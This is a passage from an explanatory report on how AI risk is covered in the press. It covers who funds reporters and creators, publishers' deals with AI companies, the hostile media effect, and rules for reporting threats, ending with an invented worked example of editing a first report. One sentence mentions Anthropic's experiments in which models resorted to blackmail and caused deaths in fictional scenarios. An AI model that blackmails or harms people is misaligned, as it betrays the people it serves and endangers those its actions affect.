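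OpenAI declined to comment on the complaint, but NBC's disclosure suggests the objection had merit. Readers should have known from the start that a group in the story was indirectly helping to pay the reporter. Tani wrote that the company was frustrated about who had paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself, so the episode is no reason to think the story was wrong.

Tarbell says it never directs coverage. People at three of the host companies told Tani that the fellows answer to the newsrooms' own editors. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* acknowledged that the fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as everyone else's. It also reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent subjects. But it also listed deepfakes, cheating, biased models and the energy use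 of data centres. These are standard topics for an AI reporter, and some matter most to people who think extinction talk is a distraction. The review didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, which would have been a much better test of the fellowship's influence.

Donors can affect coverage without editing it, by funding reporters for stories that would otherwise have none. Tarbell had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. If one Tarbell employee's guess of about 20 full-time AI reporters worldwide is roughly right, 16 more is a big change. In the Examiner's best example, NBC's fellow arrived a month before the network announced major layoffs, and NBC could still afford an AI reporter because someone else was paying.

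Semafor, which published Tani's article, had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani thought that the fellows had produced real scoops, some critical of Anthropic, but that editors should be cautious about staff paid by an organisation with a point of view. A leading media ethics expert he asked about this declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

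### Payments to online creators

Safety groups also pay video creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post story, describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for experienced creators. The fellowship required 60% of their posts during those weeks to be about AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe. This condition is more direct than any reported for Tarbell because it governs what people publish. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme.

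Sponsored creators didn't always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, told the Post he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The worst distortion the article described came from Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety. His video about Anthropic's blackmail experiments flopped at first. It got 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. The models had caused deaths only in fictional scenarios. Spartz apparently changed the title to get more viewers, which he would have wanted even without a donor.

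The industry's allies do the same less openly. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (May 2026) summarised a Wired investigation in which Taylor Lorenz found that Build American AI was courting left-of-centre influencers for undisclosed advertisements on TikTok and Instagram. Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates). "Dark money" is political spending by groups that don't have to name their donors.

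A headline from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, simplified the funding. The OpenAI money came from the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. "Funded by OpenAI's president" would be accurate, and still damaging. A New York Times reporter quoted in the newsletter Obsolete said that when an executive gives in a "personal capacity", "you can have it both ways". The company can disown the donation or take credit for it.

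Build American AI appeared again in November, in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* In it, Philip Dowdell found that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" been paid to promote mostly pro-industry articles. They had shared links that secretly passed through a tracking address before reaching the article. Dowdell connected the address to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm, partly because many of the links ended in a tag with the firm's name. An old copy of the firm's terms promised creators fees for clicks and other "conversions".

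The shared tracking links are better evidence than a spike in angry posts, because independent critics wouldn't all use the same marketing firm's links. But the links identify only the firm that handled a campaign, not the client that ordered it. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Dowdell showed that the posts promoting Nvidia's chip sales served Nvidia's interests, but not that Nvidia paid for them. His headline rightly leaves who paid as a question.

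PauseAI was less careful in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, which covered another Model Republic investigation. That investigation was about Acutus, a news site that seemed to publish AI-written articles under a fake reporter's name. PauseAI, which Acutus had attacked, described a smear campaign "that appears to lead to OpenAI". That apparent link is a reason to investigate further, and PauseAI had an obvious stake in the answer.

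Neither side is short of money. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists donations to Leading the Future of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from the Brockmans, half the figure Wright gave for Greg Brockman. But *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that the group had received no new donations in the previous quarter. By Gage's count, committees that favour restraints on AI spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $27.9 million for the industry's side. Most of that presumably went on campaigning rather than influencing the news, but both sides appear to be buying influence.

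### Publishers' deals, access and disclosure

AI companies are also business partners of the press. By January 2025 OpenAI had ties to 19 publishers and news organisations, including AP, The Atlantic and Le Monde, according to Nieman Lab (2025). That month OpenAI also agreed to fund four local newsrooms for Axios. Some of these arrangements are licensing deals, which let a company use a publisher's articles in its products. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years from its licensing deal with OpenAI.

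Other money is charitable, at least in form. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) described grants for big regional newspapers to hire AI specialists. ProPublica and the owner of the Boston Globe joined later, according to The Lenfest Institute's *Five news organizations to join Lenfest Institute AI Collaborative and Fellowship Program* (2025). In Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), an OpenAI executive said such partnerships "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". That is good public relations even if nobody asks for favourable coverage. OpenAI says the more than 50 news organisations backed by the American Journalism Project will all have the chance to get credits for its products.

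| From | To | Reported amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Regional newspapers, through the Lenfest Institute | $5 million, plus $5 million in credits; $500,000 per outlet | Axios |
| OpenAI | American Journalism Project | $5 million, plus $3 million in credits, over two years | Axios |
| Future of Life Institute | Tarbell Center | $100,000 to $1 million | Washington Examiner |
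| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tarbell Center | $100,000 to $1 million | Washington Examiner |
| Future of Life Institute | Online creators | Planned spending of $100,000 a month | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

News outlets with financial ties to AI companies don't obviously defer to them. AP and Axios both have arrangements with OpenAI, and both gave Coxon's warning a great deal of attention. Outlets can also have financial interests opposed to an AI company's. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles without permission, so it stands to gain if the company loses in court. To find out whether deals change coverage, researchers would have to compare outlets' coverage before and after signing with that of similar outlets that never signed.

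Giving reporters access costs a company much less. In August 2025, during a user revolt over its new GPT-5 model, OpenAI invited ten reporters to dinner with Sam Altman and other executives. In Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, Casey Newton wrote that the conversation was on the record, apart from some remarks over dessert, and that the executives answered nearly every question. Altman admitted that the company had "screwed some things up". OpenAI chose the guests and the week, and was able to present its side to ten reporters at once. A reporter who wants to be invited again has a reason to be polite, though Newton's column on Altman's blog post after the firebombing was hardly deferential.

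Newton's column about the dinner also shows how much a disclosure can include. It opens by disclosing that his partner works at Anthropic and links to a full ethics statement. Newton normally pays his own way at such events, but paying for his share of this meal would have been awkward, so he donated $200 to a press freedom group and told readers about the donation.

The Washington Post discloses much less. Its story about safety groups and creators mentions the Post's "content partnership" with OpenAI in one bracketed sentence, deep in the text and just after a passage about OpenAI's policy chief. The sentence leaves out how much the partnership is worth and what the Post provides. The Philadelphia Inquirer kept that sentence when it republished the story, but didn't add that the Inquirer was itself one of the first newspapers in the programme funded by OpenAI and Microsoft.

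Disclosure also has limits as a remedy. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, suggesting about $24 on average instead of about $20, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Reporters aren't paid to exaggerate in this way, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests that newsrooms shouldn't assume a disclosure in brackets resolves a conflict of interest.

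### What a funding link shows

The best evidence on how funding affects accuracy comes from medicine, where researchers can compare hundreds of studies. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 34% more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions. Yet the sponsored studies did no worse on most standard measures of bias. Sponsors can get favourable results by choosing what to study, for instance by testing a drug against a weak competitor.

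If journalism works similarly, checking individual articles for errors will miss most of the influence. Sixteen reporters could all be accurate and still leave readers with a lopsided picture if they all covered the dangers of AI, or if they all covered product launches. UK coverage relied heavily on industry sources before ChatGPT, even though no fellowship encouraged it.

A funding link is therefore a reason to look at what an outlet tends to cover and whom it leaves out, but a poor reason to reject a fact that can be checked directly. Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, a publication of the Tarbell Center, which runs a tracker of AI election spending based on official filings. Wang thinks effective altruists manufactured the whole debate, yet he relies on that tracker to trace part of the money. He was right to, because anyone can look up the filings.

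### Whether companies advertise danger

Another theory is that AI companies buy the coverage because warnings that AI might end the world make it seem extremely powerful, which attracts customers and investors. Some left-wing critics dismiss safety fears as industry hype for this reason.

The theory best fits warnings about a particular product. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing the danger of misuse. By doing so it implied, whether or not it meant to, that its product was unusually good, and it got far more publicity than a modest language model normally would. OpenAI released the full model nine months later.

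Warning that the whole industry might kill everyone is a strange way to advertise, because the warning applies equally to competitors' products and gives governments a reason to restrict all of them. Trump himself asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies. His question is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his allies' theory that the warnings are a self-interested psyop.

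Warning about AI's risks also had drawbacks for Anthropic. Curi and Caputo reported that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target partly because of his focus on safety, which was worrying for investors as Anthropic prepared to list its shares. Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares, but that is evidence only about him, not about the company. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were promoting AI's benefits to win over a hostile public. They sell AI too, so their approach suggests that fear is not good for sales.

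Anthropic may still benefit indirectly from warning about AI risk. It sells itself as the careful company, and that reputation is worth more if customers think AI is dangerous. Internal messages in which executives planned warnings to raise sales would support the theory that its warnings are marketing. So would a habit of warning loudly just before product launches and going quiet when regulators draft rules. Sales data would be weaker evidence, because a frightening new model is often also a better one, and customers may buy it only because it is better.

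### Why each side thinks the press is against it

Safety advocates complain that reporters repeat industry hype, and the industry complains that reporters are doomers. Psychologists would expect both complaints even if the coverage were fair. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same television news reports about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps. Pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students each thought the reports were biased against their own side.

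The two groups even seemed to see different broadcasts. Pro-Arab students judged 42% of the references to Israel favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16% and 57%. Each group also expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its side. The partisans who knew most about the conflict perceived the most bias.

Later research has mostly confirmed this *hostile media effect*. Glenn Hansen and Hyunjung Kim pooled 34 studies in 2011 and found a moderate average correlation, about 0.3, between being a partisan and perceiving hostile coverage. Albert Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt (2004) gave people on both sides of the debate over genetically modified food the same text, presented as either a newspaper article or a student's essay. The effect appeared only in the newspaper version, apparently because people worry about bias when they think it will reach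 a large audience. In 2020 Anne Schulz, Werner Wirth and Philipp Müller found in four European countries that people with populist views were especially likely to think the media hostile and to believe that the public agreed with them.

That fits the AI dispute well. The people who comment on its coverage tend to be committed and well informed, and they are usually thinking about what everyone else will believe after reading it. When Sacks sees a week's coverage as a psyop and a safety researcher sees the same coverage as a press release, their reactions may be better evidence about them than about the reporting.

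Complaints from both sides don't prove that a story is balanced, though editors often assume they do. Partisans complain about fair stories as well as unfair ones. If a newspaper reported that OpenAI had paid for posts when the evidence showed only that its president had given money to the group behind them, OpenAI would object, and a safety advocate might complain that the story was too soft. The story would still be wrong and unfair to OpenAI.

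## Rules for reporting threats, and whether they work

Complaints are a poor guide to whether a story is fair, so many editors turn to written rules when they report a threat. The best-known American set is the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) code of ethics, which is voluntary and unenforced but which hundreds of newsrooms have adopted or adapted. SPJ's members approved a revision in October 2026 with 93% in favour, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The revision, the first in 12 years, covers fairness in reporting allegations and the treatment of hateful material.

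### What the rules cover

Most of the rules concern names and pictures. In its 2014 code, SPJ asked journalists to "Consider the implications of identifying criminal suspects before they face legal charges." In the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Updating an Unenforceable Ethics Code in a Skeptical Age* (2026), a member of the revision committee pointed out that this sentence and one about fair trials were the code's only direct guidance on suspects. The member wanted to consider adding the presumption of innocence and advice to limit mug shots.

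Since 2021, AP has not named suspects in brief stories about minor crimes when it doesn't expect to publish follow-ups, because the name stays searchable even if the case collapses. The policy excludes violent crime, so it wouldn't have kept the Altman suspect's name out of AP's stories.

Campaigners want names withheld for a different reason, to deny attackers fame. No Notoriety, founded by the parents of a man killed in a 2012 cinema shooting in Colorado, asks outlets to use a killer's name and picture sparingly. Adam Lankford and Eric Madfis went further in *Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, But Report Everything Else* (2018). They proposed that outlets leave out every mass killer's name and face, except while police are searching for the killer, and report the rest in as much detail as they like.

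UNESCO's handbook *Terrorism and the Media* (2017) warns against guessing who carried out an attack and against relaying propaganda uncritically. RTDNA's *Code of Ethics*, written for American broadcasters, calls attribution "essential" because it helps an audience evaluate what it hears. After the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, five New Zealand news organisations agreed to limit their coverage of any white supremacist statements at the gunman's trial. He pleaded guilty, so they never had to apply the agreement to a full trial.

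The World Health Organization (WHO) has the most detailed guidance on describing methods, but it covers suicide, not attacks. It advises journalists not to describe the method or the location, not to run such stories prominently or repeat them unduly, and to tell readers where they can get help. SPJ's nearest equivalent is "Avoid pandering to lurid curiosity, even if others do."

There is less guidance on how to describe groups and scale. UNESCO warns against blaming a whole community for an attack, and the BBC tells its journalists to attribute the word "terrorist" to whoever used it. But an editor deciding how many incidents make "a wave", or how many chat messages make someone "a member", has to rely on general advice about accuracy and context.

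SPJ wanted mistakes corrected "promptly and prominently". The draft 2026 revision of its ethics code added that "speed, technology or medium do not excuse inaccuracy or unfairness", according to *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026), an AP story from The Free Speech Center. That rule would apply to most of the errors about the gunfire near Altman's home.

### Vienna, 1987

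The best evidence that a reporting rule can save lives comes from Vienna's underground. Suicides there rose sharply from 1984, and newspapers covered them sensationally. In mid-1987 a working group of the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines and opened talks with the media, which led to an agreement not to report suicides. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) reports that suicides on the underground fell by 75% in the second half of 1987, and that the fall lasted for the five years studied.

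Cox, Owens and colleagues (2013), in *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, give the numbers:

| Period | Suicides | Attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 1987 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Second half of 1987 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Even specialists have misreported these figures. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* describes a fall from 19 suicides to 3, mistakenly counting the attempts as deaths.

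The numbers are small, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If each of the 22 incidents had been equally likely to happen in either half of the year, the chance of 19 or more in the first half would be about 1 in 2,300. For the suicides alone, the chance of nine or more of the eleven in the first half would be about 1 in 31.

That calculation is too generous, though, because the working group acted when the numbers were alarmingly high, and unusually high numbers tend to fall whatever anyone does. *Predictors of suicide and suicide attempt in subway stations* (Niederkrotenthaler, Sonneck and colleagues) reports 185 suicides and 107 attempts between 1979 and 2009, an average of a little under five incidents every six months. The first half of 1987 had four times as many, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. The calculation also treats the incidents as independent,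 which they wouldn't be if people were imitating each other.

The growth of the subway may also have affected the number of suicides. *The socio-environmental determinants of railway suicide* cites a study in which subway suicides increased when more stations were operating during a period of heavy coverage. New stations could help to explain the rise before 1987, but not a sudden fall, since the network didn't shrink that summer. People might also have turned to other methods, in which case the guidelines would have changed the method without preventing the deaths.

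National figures are evidence against that. A later analysis estimated that the guidelines prevented 81 suicides a year across Austria, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 13 to 149. Other causes may have contributed, since the national suicide rate had peaked around 1986. But the effect was strongest where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers, which is hard to explain if the newspapers made no difference.

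Etzersdorfer, Voracek and Sonneck, in *A Dose-Response Relationship Between Imitational Suicides and Newspaper Distribution*, found that after Austria's largest newspaper covered a celebrity's suicide extensively, suicides by the same method increased over the next three weeks. Regional differences in the newspaper's distribution explained 40% of the variation in how much these suicides changed.

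The agreement likely saved lives, though probably fewer than the drop from 19 to 3 suggests. Cox and colleagues call the Vienna research well designed, but they rate the evidence for reporting guidelines as weaker than the evidence for physical barriers because only one study had tested the guidelines, in one setting in one country.

It is also unclear which rule worked. Viennese newspapers had agreed not to report the suicides, rather than just to leave out names or tone down headlines. Newspapers could not leave an attack on a famous executive's home unreported, so Vienna is poor evidence for a partial measure, such as running the story on the front page without the suspect's name.

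### Whether newsrooms follow the rules

Reporting rules only work if journalists follow them, and their record is mixed. In Australia, where suicide prevention groups worked with newsrooms for years, Jane Pirkis and colleagues scored news items against national guidelines. The median score rose from about 57% in 2000–01 to 75% in 2006–07. That is a big improvement, though there was no comparison country.

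Austrian newspapers have done less well with assisted suicide, a newer subject. *Media portrayals of assisted suicide before, during, and after legalization changes* found that they commonly romanticised or stigmatised it and very rarely mentioned crisis services. The guidelines were not written with assisted suicide in mind, so the newspapers weren't simply disobeying them. But the finding suggests that newsrooms don't automatically extend a rule to similar stories, which is what an editor would have to do when covering an attack on an AI company.

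Campaigns against naming killers face more open resistance. Nicole Smith Dahmen and colleagues surveyed 1,318 American newspaper journalists for a study published in 2018. Most supported covering the perpetrators of mass shootings, and they were ambivalent about whether coverage produces copycats.

A growing share of the people who break news also have no editor to hold them to a code. A third of American journalists were freelance or self-employed in 2023, according to a Pew study cited in the report that accompanies SPJ's draft. SPJ wants independent creators to use its code too, but Liz Kelly Nelson, whose organisation supports them, said in CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) that she was "not sure how relevant it is anymore".

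### Whether corrections arrive

Newspapers correct very few of their mistakes. For a study published in 2007, Scott Maier asked people who had appeared in stories in ten American daily newspapers to check those stories for errors. The papers had corrected fewer than 2% of the stories in which these people found a factual error. Some of the errors were trivial, and the papers never heard about many of them.

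A correction may not reach the people who read the original story. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tracked the web browsing of 2,525 Americans around the 2016 election and found that people who read a false story almost never saw a fact-check of it. Those fact-checks came from other websites, so a note added to the original page might reach more of its readers, but only those who return to it.

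A correction may not fully work even on people who read it. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), Emily Thorson described giving participants damaging false information about an invented politician and immediately telling some of them it was false. Those participants accepted the correction but still thought less of him than people who had never seen the claim. This matters for a private person whose name first appears under a headline about shooting at a billionaire's house, because they have a real reputation to lose and no press office to help repair it.

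This is a good reason to spend an extra ten minutes on the first version, and to send the correction everywhere the original went, including the social media accounts that promoted it and the outlets that republished it. Researchers could test this with little extra work, since publishers already know how many people click on each version.

### Rules that rest on analogy

*A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism* sorts the advice on reporting suicide into four categories: method, location, prominence and details that help people identify with the dead person. Each could also apply to reporting on an attack, since someone might copy the method, go to the location, want the same prominence or see himself in the suspect. But nobody seems to have tested any of these rules separately for attacks.

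| Decision | Usual advice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name and image | Wait for charges; avoid mug shots; don't make attackers famous | Experiments on fairness to defendants; analogy for preventing attacks |
| Motive | Attribute it; don't guess | No test of its effect on violence; justified by accuracy |
| Writings | Summarise them; don't republish | Analogy |
| Method | Leave out usable detail | Suicide research; analogy for attacks |
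| Link to a group | Describe the person's actual role | No direct test; experiments on protests and political parties |
| Scale | Separate threats from attacks; say what is unconfirmed | No direct test; experiments on political parties |
| Correction | Be prompt and prominent | Experiments on belief; little evidence that corrections reach the right people |

Of the aims behind these rules, protecting a defendant from prejudice has the best evidence. In 1999 Nancy Steblay and colleagues pooled 44 tests with 5,755 participants and found that people who had seen negative publicity about a defendant were more likely to judge him guilty. This supports leaving out a defendant's orange jail clothes, even if doing so prevents no attacks.

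The strongest analogy, to suicide reporting, supports the rule against describing an attacker's method. *Analysis of Japanese Articles about Suicides Involving Charcoal Burning* summarises earlier research that found a greater contagion effect when stories include details of the method, continue for a long time or appear on the front page. Most readers lose nothing if a reporter leaves out how an attacker got past a guard, so weak evidence is enough to justify the omission.

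Withholding a name deprives readers of more information, and the estimates of contagion from mass shootings conflict. The argument for withholding names also assumes that the attacker wanted fame. Some people who attack executives may have wanted it, but a man who thinks he is preventing human extinction might be happy to stay anonymous if his message got through. For him, the rule about writings would matter more than the rule about names.

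### The case against restraint

The public needs to know why people attack AI companies. If several attackers share a belief, officials can't respond sensibly without knowing that, and peaceful advocates can't address it in their own movement. If reports leave out the motive, readers can't check what prosecutors and politicians say about it. Names are useful too. Reporters who knew the Altman suspect's name could match him to his 34 messages on PauseAI's server and describe how slight his connection to the group was. Publishing a name also brings in more information from former classmates and colleagues who recognise it, and makes it harder for police to arrest people quietly.

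When newsrooms withhold a fact, someone else may supply a false one. In July 2024, after the fatal stabbing of three girls in Southport, England, police couldn't name the 17-year-old suspect because of his age. A false name spread online, along with a false claim that he was an asylum seeker, and riots followed. Police said the next day that the name was wrong and that the suspect had been born in Cardiff. Two days after that, a judge let the media name him, partly because of the misinformation. The case shows how fast rumours can spread when facts are withheld, but it is weaker evidence that naming him immediately would have prevented the violence, since the riots went on for several days after he was named.

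Tom Rosenstiel, an adviser on the SPJ revision, told CJR that the press was now "less of a gatekeeper and more of an annotator" of what people have already heard. That is a serious problem for rules modelled on Vienna, where a few newspapers could keep a suicide out of the news by agreeing not to report it. An outlet that leaves out a name today mostly reduces its own share of the publicity. It can still decide whether to put the name in a headline, and if it covers the story, it can tell readers which rumours are false.

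Powerful people may also use calls for restraint to discourage criticism. Altman asked for less heated rhetoric in the same post where he called an investigation of his honesty "incendiary", a word he later regretted. He had just been the target of an attack and may not have been trying to deter criticism, but a company with worse motives could make the same appeal after every threat. Reporters would then have to choose between dropping a legitimate story and seeming not to care whether someone got hurt.

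Newsrooms can combine restraint with scrutiny if they limit the restraint to coverage of the violence itself. A reporter can leave out an executive's address and still examine his company's safety record as closely as before. SPJ's draft also included the instruction to "Be vigilant and courageous about holding those with power accountable", and that duty still applies after an attack on a company.

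### Editing a first report

In this invented example, a reporter at a newspaper called the Courier learns that police have arrested but not charged a 24-year-old man over an email to an AI company, Corvane. Corvane has shown her the email, and she has found an account under the man's name on the open chat server of a protest group called Handbrake. Last month an unidentified person broke a window at Corvane's office. A former employee is suing Corvane over its safety tests.

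| First draft | Edited version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Headline: "AI doomer threatens massacre as anti-AI terror spreads" | "Police arrest man over emailed threat to AI company" | "Doomer" blames a belief that many peaceful people hold. One email doesn't show that anything is spreading. |
| "A deranged activist vowed on Tuesday to slaughter staff at Corvane." | "Police arrested a 24-year-old man on Tuesday on suspicion of emailing Corvane a threat to kill staff." | No court has found that he sent it, and no doctor has said he is ill. |
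| "John Doe, pictured, lives with his parents on Elm Street." | "Police have not announced any charges." | He may never face charges, but his name and face would stay online. The street could put his parents in danger. |
| "He wants revenge because he thinks AI will kill us all." | "The email, which Corvane showed to the Courier, mentions human extinction. Police have not given a motive." | The reporter knows what the email contains, but not why someone sent it. |
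| "Read his chilling manifesto in full here." | Cut | The summary tells readers what they need to know without giving the sender a platform. |
| "He described how to slip past guards at the side entrance." | "Corvane closed its office for the day." | The closure shows how seriously the company took the threat. The route would mainly help someone planning an attack. |
| "Doe belongs to the protest group Handbrake." | Cut for now | Nobody has confirmed that the account is his, and joining an open server doesn't make someone a member. |
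| "It was the second attack on Corvane in a month." | "Last month someone broke a window at the office. Police have not linked the two incidents." | An email is a threat, not an attack, and the window may have nothing to do with AI. |
| "Corvane urged its reckless critics to de-escalate." | "Corvane urged 'reckless' critics to 'de-escalate' but gave no examples. A former employee is suing the company over its safety tests." | "Reckless" is the company's opinion. Readers should know that it has a reason to want less criticism. |
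| Nothing | "The Courier published this story at 4 pm and will list any corrections here." | Readers can see how early the report is and where to look for changes. |

Some of these decisions depend on facts that could change by the evening. If the man were still at large and police thought he was dangerous, the Courier should publish his name and picture so that people could avoid him. If prosecutors charged him with a serious crime, most editors would name him, with good reason. Once the reporter confirmed that the account was his, she could write that he had posted six messages on Handbrake's open server, say what was in them, and include the group's response.

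The sentence about the lawsuit is the most debatable. Including it would be unfair if Corvane had only reported a threat, but the company chose to bring up its critics, so what they are criticising is relevant. The Courier should still ask Corvane for its answer to the lawsuit and print it.

If police release the man on Wednesday because someone else had used his email account, the Courier should give the edited story a new headline and a note at the top, post the news on every account that carried the original, and alert any outlet that republished it. If it had published the first draft, it would also have to explain to the man why it had called him deranged and put his face on its website.
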